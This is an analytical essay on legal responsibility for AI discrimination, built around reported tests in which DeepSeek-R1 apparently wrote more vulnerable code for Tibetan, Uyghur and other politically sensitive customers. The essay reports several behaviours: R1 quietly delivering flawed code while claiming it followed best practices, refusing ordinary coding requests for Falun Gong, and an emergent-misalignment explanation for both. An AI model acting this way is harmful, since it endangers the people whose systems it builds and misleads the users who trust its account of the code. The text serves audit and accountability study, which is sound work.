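# Assigning responsibility when the cause of an AI model's discrimination is unknown

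## One case of discrimination and three possible causes

Companies use AI models to screen job applicants, assess loans, answer customers and write software. Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union covers many of these uses, but lawmakers wrote most of it with human decision-makers in mind, and a court can't question a model about its reasons as it would a person. Researchers outside the company can sometimes show that a model gives one group worse results than another without being able to tell whether someone ordered the difference, whether it came from the training material, or whether the model generalised in a way nobody asked for. A judge, regulator or company may then have to decide who is responsible for the harm without knowing its cause.

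A well-documented example comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which reports the US security company's tests of DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce text and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. The testers asked R1 for code in requests that differed only in whom the code was for.

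They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. They began each prompt with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a phrase about the customer, such as a financial institution, an organisation in Taiwan, or one run by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of western China. The phrases and their combinations made 121 configurations. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, they gave R1 each task five times under each configuration, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second AI model then graded the security of every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this AI judge, a human annotator graded 85 of the answers on the same scale. The judge's accuracy in identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

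When the prompt named no customer, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When it asked for code for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. The control system may account for part of the rise. The Washington Post, which reported the tests two months before CrowdStrike published them, gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. If both figures come from the same runs, the mention of Tibet accounts for 4.4 points and the control system for the other 3.8.

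R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. Some of its flawed answers looked sound. Asked to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 produced invalid code with passwords written directly into it, but said the code followed PayPal's best practices. For a Uyghur group's website, it built working sign-up and administration pages but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the pages holding users' data. The same request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

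The effect may be smaller than CrowdStrike reported. The company has a commercial interest in alarming results about AI-written code, and its article ends with an invitation to try its products. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had selected its most striking configurations, and gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, could not reproduce the effect. However, Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reported a similar pattern in newer models. When the customer was a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model, rose by 130%. The score stayed flat for Kimi K2.5, also Chinese, and fell by 18% for the American model Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services, and it said it had no proof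 of intentional flaws.

### The three explanations

The Washington Post gave three explanations for R1's behaviour in its September 2025 report. Midian182's TechSpot article *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* attributes them to the security company, while Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* attributes them to the newspaper. DeepSeek had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

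One explanation is a **directive**, meaning a human decision that the model should treat a group differently, carried out through a prompt, a filter or training. On this view, R1 followed the Chinese government's line, either by refusing to help certain groups or by quietly giving them code that is easy to attack. The US congressman Darin LaHood took the results as evidence of hostile action by the Chinese Communist Party, but Uren thought the technical findings did not entirely justify that reading. The press accounts also mention a commercial variant, in which DeepSeek gave American customers the safest code to win their business. That would also be a directive, because a decision to give one group safer code leaves the others with less safe code.

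**Skewed data** is a more innocent possibility. This means training material in which a group is under-represented, badly represented or linked to poor outcomes, without anyone intending it. Programmers in Tibet may have published less code than programmers in the United States, or worse code, and a model trained on it could reproduce the difference whenever a request mentions Tibet. This explanation fits Taiwan less well, because Taiwan has a large technology industry and R1 still wrote weaker code for it. It fits Falun Gong even less, since there is no obvious body of Falun Gong software for a model to imitate. CrowdStrike's list of places and groups contains no poor region free of political dispute, so its tests cannot distinguish the effect of politics from that of a shortage of good examples.

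The remaining possible cause is **model inference**, the model's own unrequested generalisation that a group should get worse treatment. Like skewed data, it begins with training material. But instead of copying bad Tibetan code from that material, the model picks up hostility from descriptions of Tibetans and applies it to coding, where it doesn't belong. The press accounts describe this as R1 deciding on its own to write worse code for regions it associates with rebels. The flaw rate for the militant group Islamic State, 42.1%, was higher than the rates for Tibet and Taiwan, which would fit a model that writes worse code for groups with worse reputations. However, an order to obstruct banned organisations could produce the same ranking, because China also bans Islamic State.

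A group label can change a model's technical work even when there is no question of a political order. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested two American models on programming problems accompanied by irrelevant descriptions of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, the descriptions were associated with 1.54 percentage points fewer correct answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.4 to 5.7% more from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern by group. The study therefore makes it believable that code quality could differ between groups without anyone ordering it, but does little to explain why Tibet in particular should get insecure code.

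CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to assess the reason, but it offered an explanation it found plausible. Chinese rules require generative AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training steps to make its models conform. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested instead that political training had taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and that this association affected the code it wrote, a kind of side effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. In this explanation, people decided that the model should conform, and the model generalized from that training to behavior they had not asked for. The discrimination would then result from both a directive and model inference, so attributing it to a single cause would leave out part of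 the explanation.

### An order to harm and an order to censor

"Directive" covers two different kinds of order, which is part of the difficulty. A developer might tell its engineers to make the model write weaker code for Uyghur organisations, which is an order to harm a group. Or it might tell them to make the model avoid the subject of Falun Gong, which is an order to censor a topic but could also harm the group in ways nobody planned.

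Orders to censor are well documented. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that China's internet regulator makes developers prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Developers must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen offers similar evidence of an order to write bad code.

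The two harms in the R1 tests may therefore have different causes. A refusal to write code for Falun Gong is close to the expected result of an order to censor. In some refusals, R1's written reasoning included the sentence "Assisting them might be against policies". Insecure code for a Uyghur website is further from what any known order would produce, so explaining it requires either a secret instruction or an unplanned side effect. A court that looked for a single cause of both harms could easily blame a developer for too much or too little.

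An order to censor a topic can harm a group even if nobody meant harm. If the forbidden topic is the name of a religious community, a model that follows the order will in practice turn away the community's members whenever they say who they are.

### How a model is made and who controls each stage

A directive, skewed data or an unrequested generalisation has to enter the system at some stage, and different companies control different stages. In bulk training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, which sets its **weights**, the numbers that determine how it responds. **Post-training** then adjusts those weights to shape the model's conduct, for instance with human ratings of its answers or with written guidelines. When the model runs, it usually receives a **system prompt** before the user's words. This is a set of standing instructions. Separate filters may also check the model's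 inputs and outputs. The company that trains the model is the **developer**, and the company that uses it on customers, applicants or staff is the **deployer**.

| Stage | Who controls it | How a group could come off worse |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk training | The developer, and indirectly whoever shapes the public text it collects | Scarce, poor or hostile material about the group; deliberate removal of material |
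| Post-training | The developer, and any company that later adapts the weights | Trained refusals; side effects of political or safety training |
| System prompt | The company running the service, often the deployer | An instruction about the group, or simply a mention of it |
| Outside filters | The company hosting the model, or the deployer | A block on the group's name |

Some stages are harder to interfere with than others. Ball and Hackemann judge that changing bulk training has the deepest effect but requires the developer's whole training operation and very large computing resources. Changing post-training requires access to the weights. Changing a system prompt or filter is easy and takes little expertise, but the effect is superficial. So a deployer that can't train a model can still give it a discriminatory instruction.

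CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or online service. That rules out DeepSeek's own filters and hidden instructions as the source, leaving bulk training and post-training as possible sources. But the testers had put the group's name in the system prompt, which the deployer often writes in ordinary use. If a software firm truthfully wrote there that its client was a Uyghur community centre, the firm would have supplied the trigger for the discrimination, and DeepSeek's weights would have produced the response.

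Tests of a hosted service leave more possible causes open. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that providers may add instructions or filters that customers cannot see, so it limits its conclusions to the behaviour of the service. Training and filtering can overlap in Chinese models. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), their developers apply legally required content restrictions both in training and in filters on the online service.

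Related models can differ as well. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 gave the main type of censored response to about 13% of them. This is consistent with DeepSeek having strengthened the censorship in R1's later training, but *R1dacted* selected the prompts because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would censor fewer of them.

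One organization's directive can also skew another's training data. The Chinese government filters much of the public text in Simplified Chinese, and Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their own answers when users wrote in that script. The state intended the gaps in the text, but a Western developer that collected it may not have intended them or known about them.

The company that deals with the customer may not know whose model it is using. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run or alter them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that businesses across the US economy already use Chinese open-weight models. A company can adapt such a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The person who receives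 the bad code, or whose application is rejected, may then see only the last of several companies involved.

### The legal vocabulary

A **protected trait** is a characteristic on which a law forbids discrimination, such as race, ethnicity, religion, sex, age or disability. Uyghur ethnicity and Falun Gong belief fit that description. A location in Tibet fits it less clearly, and a claimant would have to show that the location is a proxy for ethnicity or religion. Supporters of Islamic State could not claim protection for their membership of a militant group. A particular statute might not cover a coding assistant at all, since discrimination laws usually apply to specified areas such as employment, housing or credit.

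American lawyers distinguish two main discrimination claims. **Disparate treatment** means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as rejecting job applicants because they are Muslim, and it generally requires intent. **Disparate impact** means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The usual example is a minimum height for a job, which excludes more women than men. The employer must be able to justify it even if nobody meant to exclude women. EU law has a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination does not require intent, which matters a great deal for AI.

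The **burden of proof** is the duty to convince the court of a fact, and whoever bears it loses if the fact stays uncertain. In most US civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", so a probability just above 50% is enough. Many courts in EU countries instead describe the standard as whether the judge is convinced, which sounds stricter.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer ordered its model to harm a group, a 35% chance that skewed data caused the harm, and a 25% chance that the model generalised unprompted. (The figures are invented, and the causes are treated as mutually exclusive.) No single cause is more likely than not. The claimant therefore loses if the claim requires proof of the order, even if nobody doubts that the model treated the group worse, but wins if it only requires proof that the harm came from the developer's training, by whichever route.

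### Why the cause matters

In the United States, the cause of the discrimination can determine which legal claim is available. An order to harm a group is the clearest case of disparate treatment. If the model generalised on its own, there may be no person whose intent a claimant could prove. The claimant would then be more likely to argue disparate impact, where the relevant statute allows it, or that the model is a defective product. An order to censor falls between these cases, because the refusals result from a deliberate choice about a named group, but the insecure code may be a consequence that nobody chose. In the EU, the cause has less influence on the choice of claim because direct discrimination does not require intent.

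The cause still affects whom to pursue in either system. A hostile line in the system prompt points to the company that wrote it, while a fault in the weights points to the developer or to a company that later altered them. A deployer that knew of the fault and kept using the model may also have to answer for that decision.

The remedy also depends on the cause. A deployer can delete a bad instruction in minutes, but changing the instructions won't reliably repair a fault in the weights. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test of changing instructions and editing weights by Hirundo, a company that sells modified models. Its researchers had Qwen3-Coder build the same web application many times for different customers. When they added an instruction to write secure code, the applications for a US defence contractor were still 27% more likely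 to be open to attack than those for a neutral customer. After they edited the weights to remove the model's political alignment, that gap and two others they had measured disappeared.

Hirundo has an obvious interest in this result, which comes from one application and one fairly small model. If the result holds up, a court could order an effective repair without deciding who was at fault. But the repair would not show who was at fault, because an edit that removes political training might work equally well on a deliberate order to harm and an accidental side effect.

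## Checking that the difference is real

Arguing about what caused a difference between groups only makes sense if the difference is real, which can be hard to establish with language models. A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and it can change its answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Either kind of variation can produce a gap between two groups even when group membership did not affect the answers.

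The usual method is a **counterfactual test**, in which a tester sends a model the same request with only the group label changed and compares the answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the design to labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names and found that White-sounding names drew more replies than Black-sounding ones. A model is easier to test than an employer because a tester can send it the same request thousands of times.

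### How to run a counterfactual test

The tester first keeps everything except the label the same, including the task, the settings, the grader and the rest of the prompt. Every group must get every task. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and accidentally broke this rule in one part of their study by giving Black and White names different applications. An apparent effect of 0.32 points fell to 0.01 once they compared the names on the same applications.

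A tester should choose the group label as carefully as the task, and should try several cues for the same group. A prompt can say that a website is "run by Uyghurs", give the client a Uyghur name or put the office in a Uyghur city. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group led to different average results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found, over 14.8 million prompts, that the choice of cue changed the size of the measured bias and even its direction. If only one cue produces a gap, the tester has found a difference for that cue, which may not extend to the group.

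Changing a label such as a patient's gender also changes the wording, so the test needs a comparison with rewordings that keep the label the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they kept the gender and reworded one sentence. Someone who had run only the first test would have concluded that R1 was very sensitive to gender.

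A rewording used as a baseline should change about as much text as the label does. On one question about patient care, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when the rewording changed 5% of the text, and 14% when it changed 60%. Repeating the identical prompt is also necessary, but it only measures the randomness in a model's answers. Yang and colleagues reran an earlier medical study on two Llama models and found that 14 of 24 effects were larger than that randomness, but 12 of the 14 disappeared when they used rewordings as the baseline.

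The tester also has to record which way the answers move, because treatment can be unequal even when the rates of change are equal. Suppose a rewording and a change of gender each flip 14% of answers. If the rewording moves half of those answers in the patient's favour and half against, while the change of gender always moves them against women, only the change of gender shows discrimination. Yang and colleagues recorded the direction of change using biographies of professors and nurses. Making the person female consistently shifted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model towards "nurse", although it changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a rewording did.

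Two further checks show whether the test itself works. One uses a neutral label that should make no difference, such as an invented company name or a patient's age raised by one year. If the neutral label produces a gap, the method is faulty. In the other check, the tester plants a difference and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings. Their analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not distinguish a planted 0.10 from zero, so the study could have missed a real disparity that small.

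The format of the question also affects the result. When the same two researchers showed models identical applications side by side under names of different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Such an obvious comparison gives no estimate of bias, so the researchers relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality. Even in those rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, as large as any demographic effect they measured. A tester who doesn't vary the order could mistake this order effect for bias.

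The last step is to correct for the number of comparisons. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. A tester who compares 20 labels that have no effect with a baseline should therefore expect about one "significant" result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Naming the main comparison before collecting data also helps, because nobody can then choose it for its result.

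Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, and none was statistically significant after correction, but they didn't conclude that the models were fair. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported a ranking penalty of 0.067 places against one group. Their hiring data were precise enough to rule out a penalty that large, but their lending and triage data were not. A company that relies on an audit that found no disparity should be able to state the smallest disparity the audit could have ruled out.

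### What the DeepSeek figures show

CrowdStrike's published figures are enough for a rough calculation. Fifty tasks with five runs each give 250 answers per configuration. The two rates to compare are 19% with no customer and 27.2% for the Tibetan control system, and their average is 23.1%. The standard test divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) = 0.082 / 0.0377 ≈ 2.2

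A z of 2.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. For a single comparison chosen in advance, that would count as significant.

But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline, and it published this one. If no label had any effect, about six of the 120 would still pass the 5% test, and in about three of those the named customer would get vulnerable code more often than the baseline. The Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. To reach it, R1 would have had to write vulnerable code for the Tibetan control system about 33% of the time.

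The evidence that naming Tibet itself has an effect is weaker. The rate for Tibet differs by 4.4 points from the 22.8% that Tom's Hardware gives for control systems with no group named. If naming Tibet had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four (z ≈ 1.1, p ≈ 0.26).

One published figure does clear the threshold. R1's flaw rate for Islamic State was 42.1%, and R1 refused 61% of that group's requests. If the refusals left about 98 answers to grade, comparing 42.1% with 22.8% gives a z of about 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.0003. This result still needs caution, because the tasks R1 agreed to do may have been harder to write securely than those it refused.

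These calculations assume that every percentage except the Islamic State figure is based on 250 answers, and that all the figures come from the same runs. The first assumption has a little support, because 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250 answers and 22.8% is exactly 57. However, a quarter of all percentages with one decimal place match a whole number of answers out of 250, so this could be a coincidence.

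The calculations also treat the 250 answers as independent, although they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. If the mention of Tibet worsens the answers to only a few tasks, the evidence is closer to 50 observations than to 250, and z is too high. But both configurations used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would remove the variation between easy and hard tasks, which could raise z. Knowing which effect is larger would require the results for each task.

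The AI judge also adds some uncertainty. It was 91% accurate on 85 answers, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. If it made errors equally often for all customers, a real gap would look smaller. But if it could see who the code was for and marked Tibetan customers' code more harshly, its errors could create a false gap. It is safer to remove the customer's name before grading.

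CrowdStrike wrote that several labels, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, produced statistically significant differences, but it printed neither the tests nor the full results. Uren pointed out that readers can't tell how R1 did for Tibet outside control systems, and assumed that those results were less bad. CrowdStrike could settle much of this by publishing one table with the task, customer, run and grade for each answer. The list of 121 phrases fits a design with 13 named organisations plus 108 combinations of 12 contexts and nine options for place or group (including none). Each place or group would then have about 3,000 answers, enough for even a 4.4-point gap to give a z of about 3.9 and pass the strict threshold.

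### The failed replication

gersonkroiz, working with Aditya Singh, tried to reproduce the effect with two of CrowdStrike's prominent trigger phrases and a control. They gave R1 20 tasks with five runs each, had an AI judge grade the code from 1 to 5, and saw no noticeable difference. They tried again with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, such as whether an attacker could slip commands into a database query. Then they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark by Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. Again they saw no difference.

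How much this shows depends on **power**, the probability that a test of a given size detects a real effect. The table gives the power of each test at the 5% level, first for the 8.2-point gap CrowdStrike reported and then for the 4.4 points that Tibet may account for. It is unclear from the post whether the 282 samples apply to each label or to all three together, so the table shows both readings.

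| Test | Answers per label | Power for 8.2 points | Power for 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, five runs | 100 | 28% | 11% |
| Benchmark, 282 samples per label | 282 | 64% | 23% |
| Benchmark, 282 samples in total | 94 | 26% | 10% |
| A rerun at CrowdStrike's size | 250 | 59% | 20% |

The first test would probably have missed the effect even if CrowdStrike was right. The benchmark test is more informative if it had 282 samples per label. Taken together, the two tests would miss an 8.2-point effect about 26% of the time. With no effect at all, both would come up empty about 90% of the time. The failure is therefore about three and a half times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one of 8.2 points, which is a real but moderate reason to doubt CrowdStrike's figure. For a 4.4-point effect the ratio is only 1.3, which is hardly evidence either way. (The pair reported what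 they noticed and not a formal test, so these numbers are approximate.)

The two teams may also have measured different things. In the test graded from 1 to 5, R1's code was vulnerable about 85% of the time with no trigger phrase, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. One commenter who read the answers thought the code really was that insecure. Either the tasks were harder or the grading was stricter, and a label can add little to a rate that high. If mentioning Tibet raised the odds of a flaw by the same factor as in CrowdStrike's test, the rate would rise only from 85% to about 90%. A test with 100 answers per label would detect that increase about a fifth of the time.

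The pair acknowledged that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike's article left out many details they would have needed. A decisive rerun would use CrowdStrike's own tasks and grading instructions and name one comparison in advance, so that no correction for multiple comparisons was necessary. It would need about 410 answers per label for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.2 points, or about 1,500 for a difference of 4.4 points. Most regulators and law firms could make that many requests.

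### Larger audits of generated code

*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) reports a far bigger test of whether irrelevant labels change the code models write. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, collected 30.73 million Python programs from seven models on 542 fixed tasks. They told the models to take on a persona with one of 20 gender labels, 112 countries or 234 occupations. They measured whether each program passed its tests and how closely it resembled a reference solution.

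With so many labels, some will always look better than others. The researchers used a shuffling test to find out how much of the spread was chance. For countries it works like this:

1. Subtract each task's average score from the scores of all the programs for that task, so that hard tasks don't count against the countries that happened to get more of them.
2. Average what remains for each country, and measure how widely the country averages spread.
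3. Shuffle the scores among the countries within each task, and measure the spread again. The labels now mean nothing, so any spread is chance. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Divide the real spread by the typical shuffled spread. A ratio of 1 means that the real labels separate the programs no more than meaningless ones do.

Before shuffling, country looked like the most important label because it had the widest spread in resemblance to the reference solution in 12 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. After shuffling, its median ratio was 1.00, and only two of the 14 combinations were significant. Each country had fewer programs than each gender label or occupation, and averages of small samples vary more.

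The evidence for an effect of occupation was stronger, with a median ratio of 1.29 and significant results in ten of the 14. But the effect was tiny, a median of 0.141 points of resemblance. With 30 million programs, a difference can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter in practice. In the six combinations where the models solved most tasks, occupation had no significant effect on whether the code passed its tests. The occupations with the worst results also varied from model to model. The gender results were hard to interpret too, because Eren and colleagues could not separate the meaning of the labels from their wording.

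For the R1 case, the audit is mainly a reason to be cautious about raw country differences. It does not refute CrowdStrike's finding, since it measured no security flaws, included no Chinese model and assigned the persona to the model instead of the customer. A test of overall spread can also miss a single badly treated group. If one country out of 112 scored below the others by five times the chance spread, the ratio would rise only from 1.00 to about 1.11, which could easily pass for noise. Comparing that country directly with the rest would reveal the gap, so a claimant who belongs to one group needs that comparison.

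Gupta and colleagues directly compared each of 18 descriptions of a developer with a neutral prompt on 1,055 programming problems. Gemini did worse with all 18 descriptions than with the neutral prompt, and eight of the differences had p-values below 0.05. After correction for 18 comparisons, only one difference was still significant. Given a description of a junior, non-binary Indian developer, Gemini solved 64.0% of the problems, compared with 67.6% under the neutral prompt. It solved 78 problems only under the neutral prompt and 40 only under this description. The researchers had also tested five ways of wording the description and picked the one that drew the most references to the developer's background, so other wordings might have had less effect.

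The apparent improvement in GPT-OSS-120B needs a correction of a different kind. The model often ran out of room before finishing, and it lost 275 answers under the neutral prompt but only about 203 under the average description. The published percentages fit a total of all 1,055 problems, which suggests that missing answers counted as failures. Among the answers it finished, the success rates come to about 49.6% and 51.0%, so the average gain shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1.4. (Most of the missing answers were to hard problems, so this is only a rough adjustment.)

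The study found no pattern in security flaws, but this is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. An automatic scanner flagged 40 issues, all of low severity, in about 20,000 Gemini programs. That is about two per description, too few to show even a doubling. GPT-OSS had 916 issues, ranging from 34 to 71 per description, compared with 48 for the neutral prompt. The programming tasks came from competitive programming, where solutions rarely handle passwords, logins or databases. R1's code for Uyghur and Tibetan customers went wrong in those areas.

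### How large a gap has to be

A gap can be real and still be too small for a court or regulator to act on. In US employment law, the best-known measure of a gap's size is the **four-fifths rule**. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If an employer selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants, the ratio is 74%, and the agencies would expect the employer to justify its method. The rule is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines. The Justice Department declared the guidelines unlawful in June 2026, according to the federal personnel agency OPM, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind them, according to the law firm Ogletree.

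Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies meant the rule as a rough guide for choosing which employers to examine, and that the Supreme Court has given it no more weight than that. Software developers often mistake it for a legal test. A ratio below 80% is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove disparate impact.

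For R1, the result depends on whether the ratio compares good outcomes or bad ones. The request for a Tibetan control system got code without vulnerabilities 72.8% of the time, and the request with no customer got it 81% of the time. That ratio is 0.90, which passes. But the ratio of vulnerable code is 27.2 to 19, or 1.43, so the Tibetan customer faces a 43% higher risk of a flaw. Both ratios describe the same 8.2-point difference. The first fits the rule's wording better, because the rule compares rates of selection, which is the good outcome. That makes sense for hiring, but it tends to hide differences in rare harms. If a model wrote dangerous code for 1% of one group's requests and 10% of another's, the ratio of good outcomes would be 0.91, which passes even though the second group's risk is ten times as high.

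The rule also ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and one with ten. Both hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would appear to discriminate against men. Even at the larger firm, the p-value is about 0.10. Courts therefore also use statistical tests, with significance cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%, and some ask separately whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

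A p-value of 0.03 for the Tibetan control system would meet the ordinary 5% cut-off, but whether a claimant can use that cut-off depends on where the figure came from. If the claimant relies on CrowdStrike's published example, the result has to be corrected for the other 119 comparisons, because the company picked it out of the full list. No correction is needed if the claimant runs a new test of Tibetan customers alone, since that is a single comparison. In both cases, the p-value is how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the label made no difference, so 0.03 does not mean a 97% probability that R1 discriminates. The civil standard of "more likely than not" concerns the probability of the claim given all the evidence.

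The difference in R1's refusals is more likely to pass all these checks. R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong. If it refused even 5% of the same requests for other customers, then with 250 responses per group z would be about 10, far beyond any threshold in use. It would have answered 55% of the requests for Falun Gong and 95% of those for other customers, a ratio of 0.58, which also fails the four-fifths rule. But CrowdStrike compared R1's refusals with those of Western models, while a claimant needs a comparison with R1's refusals for other customers. On another set of coding problems, gersonkroiz found that R1 worked normally for a company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

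## Narrowing the cause with outside tests and company records

Once a tester has shown that a difference is real, further tests can narrow the cause, because the three causes tend to leave different patterns. A directive should produce a gap that matches the interests of whoever gave the order and begins when someone carries it out. Skewed data should produce a gap wherever good training material is scarce, even for groups that no government or company opposes. Model inference should produce a gap that matches a group's reputation, and the gap can spread to tasks and groups that nobody had in mind.

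The table lists what to expect from each cause. The entries are tendencies, since each cause can enter at several stages.

| Test | Directive | Skewed data | Model inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the weights without the company's filters | Gap disappears if the order was in a filter, stays if it was in training | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Remove or change the system prompt | Gap disappears if the order was in the prompt | Gap usually stays | Gap may shrink if the prompt set it off |
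| Compare the model before and after post-training | Gap usually appears afterwards | Gap is usually there before | Either |
| Compare successive versions | Gap starts or stops abruptly | Gap changes as the data change | Gap may come and go unpredictably |
| Compare languages | Gap follows the scope of the order | Gap is larger where good text about the group is scarce | Gap is larger where text about the group is hostile |
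| Compare other developers' models | Gap appears where developers face the same order | Gap appears where developers used similar text | Gap appears where text or training methods are similar |
| Try groups that are equally disliked but not politically sensitive | No gap | Gap only if good material is scarce | Gap |
| Try groups with little good material but no bad reputation | No gap | Gap | No gap |

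### Removing filters and prompts

A refusal that comes from a model's weights can look like the work of a filter. In some of CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code, and then answered with a single line declining to help. There was no filter in these tests, so R1 must have learned the behaviour in training. Someone who saw such a sudden stop in DeepSeek's app would probably have blamed a filter.

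An outsider can't switch off the filters on a hosted model but can sometimes detect them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes instead of answers to some sensitive prompts, which suggests that a filter blocked those prompts before they reached the model.

If the gap is still there in the weights, all three causes remain possible. Post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills (Lin 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*), so a tester can't remove it to find a neutral model underneath. Testing the weights alone can also miss discrimination that arises elsewhere in a product. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give the example of a résumé-reading program that is unbiased by itself but contributes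 to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off score. Testing the whole product first and then its parts is therefore safer.

The system prompt needs a separate test, because even the position of a group label can affect a model's output. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. CrowdStrike put its customer labels there, so anyone rerunning the test should also try them in the user's message.

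An outsider often can't remove the whole prompt, because the developer may have added hidden instructions. Neumann and colleagues warn that asking the model to recite these instructions is unreliable, because some prompts include an instruction to keep them confidential.

Removing a prompt can shrink the gap even if the prompt gave no order about any group. Some image generators first pass the user's request to a language model, with standing instructions to interpret and expand it. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, found that removing these instructions weakened the link between gender and neutral requests such as "a botanist". The language model had been filling in missing details with stereotypes. An investigator therefore also has to read the prompt to see whether it gave an order about a group.

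### Before and after post-training

Some developers publish both the finished model and the **base model**, which has been through bulk training only. If the gap appears in the finished model but not in the base model, it arose in post-training. This is not proof of a directive, even though companies use post-training to carry out their policies.

A developer may not have intended a bias that is stronger in its finished model than in the base version. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models from ten developers with their base versions. Each model chose between two job applicants 121,600 times, with one applicant's name and graduation year changed to signal race, sex and age. The finished models were 3.6% less likely than the base models to call back older applicants, and the shift occurred in eight of the ten. It is unlikely that all eight developers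 deliberately trained their models to mark down older people.

One of the ten developers, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes intermediate versions of its Olmo models. Bone and colleagues used them to trace the increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This stage also improved the model's ability to match applicants to jobs more than any other stage did. Material meant to make a model more useful can therefore also add bias, either because the examples are skewed or because the model generalises from them.

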